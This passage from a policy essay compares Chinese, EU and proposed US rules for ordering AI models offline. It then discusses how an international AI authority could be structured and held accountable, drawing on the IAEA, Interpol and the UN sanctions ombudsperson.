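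China's cabinet plans to speed up work on a broader AI law in 2026, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). In November, officials also announced safety standards covering AI from development to use, though the reports gave no timetable, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026).

China Briefing's *China’s Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* explains that most standards are formally voluntary, but regulators often use them to judge whether a company has obeyed binding laws. A company may therefore learn only during an investigation that a "recommended" standard it ignored was close to compulsory.

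China's rules openly state a purpose that most democracies would reject. The draft, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, requires organisations that develop AI to arrange ethics reviews to confirm that it neither endangers lives nor undermines "the Communist Party-led social order". A final trial version followed in April 2026. The same committee can therefore block a model for helping people make poisons or for helping them organise a protest.

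Chinese law gives companies some formal protection. They can sue government agencies over unlawful orders, and a compensation law covers wrongful orders to suspend a business. But the courts are under the Party's leadership, and nobody can use these laws to sue the Party itself.

### The four regimes compared

The table applies the seven conditions to the two American bills, the Commission's powers and China's present rules.

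| | AI Kill Switch Act | European Commission | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Yes, if Congress passes it | Yes | Yes, if Congress passes it | Partly: general laws, but no AI statute |
| Triggers | Partly: listed incidents, some very broad | Partly: clearer for urgent orders than for recalls | Partly: a clear computing limit, but broad traits | Partly: published, but some are political |
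| Reasons | To Congress, but not to the company | Yes, for binding decisions | None promised in the sponsors' summary | On paper, for ordinary penalties |
| Review | Partly: independent court, no deadline | Partly: independent courts, no deadline | None promised in the sponsors' summary | Weak: courts are under Party leadership |
| Equal application | No: commercial providers only | Partly: military and national-security AI is exempt | Unclear | Weak: the Party is beyond the courts' reach |
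| Expiry | No | No | No fixed date | No fixed date |
| Remedy | No compensation clause | Damages for serious breaches | None promised in the sponsors' summary | Compensation on paper |

The Commission does best, mainly because of courts and treaty rules that are much older than the AI Act. American companies would also have general protections under the Constitution and administrative law, so the gaps in the two bills are smaller in practice than they look in the table. The gaps still matter, because a company would have to argue for those protections in court while its model was offline.

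None of the four sets an end date for orders or clearly binds the government's own most dangerous projects. Adding an end date takes one sentence, but binding the government is much harder because the officials drafting the law would have to accept the limit themselves.

### An international authority

Even a legitimate national regulator has no authority over a data centre in another country. Sanders and Casar want the United States to pursue agreements, and policies such as export controls, to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world". People in other countries would then live with decisions made by officials they could not vote for. According to Roll Call, President Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

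Choosing members is difficult because the states with the most power over AI represent few of the people it affects. The United States and China, the first council members under MIRI's draft treaty, have about a fifth of the world's population, and only about 4% of the world's people would be represented on the council by a government they had elected. Countries outside the treaty could have their AI projects attacked under rules they had no part in writing.

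Giving every country one vote would give small countries too much weight, since Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would count as much as India. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 35-member board is a compromise, with 13 countries chosen largely for their advanced nuclear technology and 22 elected by the wider membership. An AI board could similarly reserve some seats for the countries that build chips and models and let other countries elect the rest.

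Excluding authoritarian governments would make the board more democratic but leave out China, without which a global limit on AI could hardly work. Including them is also risky, as Interpol's experience shows. Interpol's constitution forbids political activity, but China used its alert system for years to pursue Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist living in Germany. Police in several countries stopped or detained him before Interpol deleted the alert in 2018.

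Limiting what the authority can know and do probably protects better than trying to admit only good governments. For example, its inspectors could count chips without sharing a list of users.

An authoritarian member can also influence what counts as safe. China has led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Many cover harmless subjects such as smart manufacturing, and other countries usually have to approve a standard before it becomes international. But a treaty that adopted whatever "security" standards existed could import a political test that no government had voted for.

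People wrongly affected by an international authority's orders would need somewhere to appeal. In 2001 a United Nations committee put the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and governments froze his assets. He had no way to see or answer the evidence. In 2008 the EU's top court struck down the European law freezing his assets because it violated his rights to be heard and to effective review. The UN created an ombudsperson to review such cases in 2009 and took Kadi off the list in 2012. An AI authority should have a similar ombudsperson from the start, because a company is unlikely to survive an eleven-year wait for a decision.

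Some people may think all this matters less than whether the authority works. Raz's account partly supports them, because a farmer in Nigeria with no voice on the council still has good reason to want it to stop a model that might kill everyone. Buchanan and Keohane would not accept effectiveness alone as grounds for legitimacy, and they also doubt that a government's consent is enough. An authoritarian government's consent is weak evidence of what its people want, and a poor country may sign because refusing would do it too much harm.

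An effective authority can reasonably act without people's consent when its task is narrow, the danger threatens nearly everyone and there is no time to consult them. Effectiveness is a much weaker justification once the authority starts deciding how much medical progress to give up for safety, or which countries may have advanced chips, because people can reasonably disagree about those choices. Two governments could therefore start an emergency agreement on their own, provided it lapses after three years unless other countries have elected members to its board.
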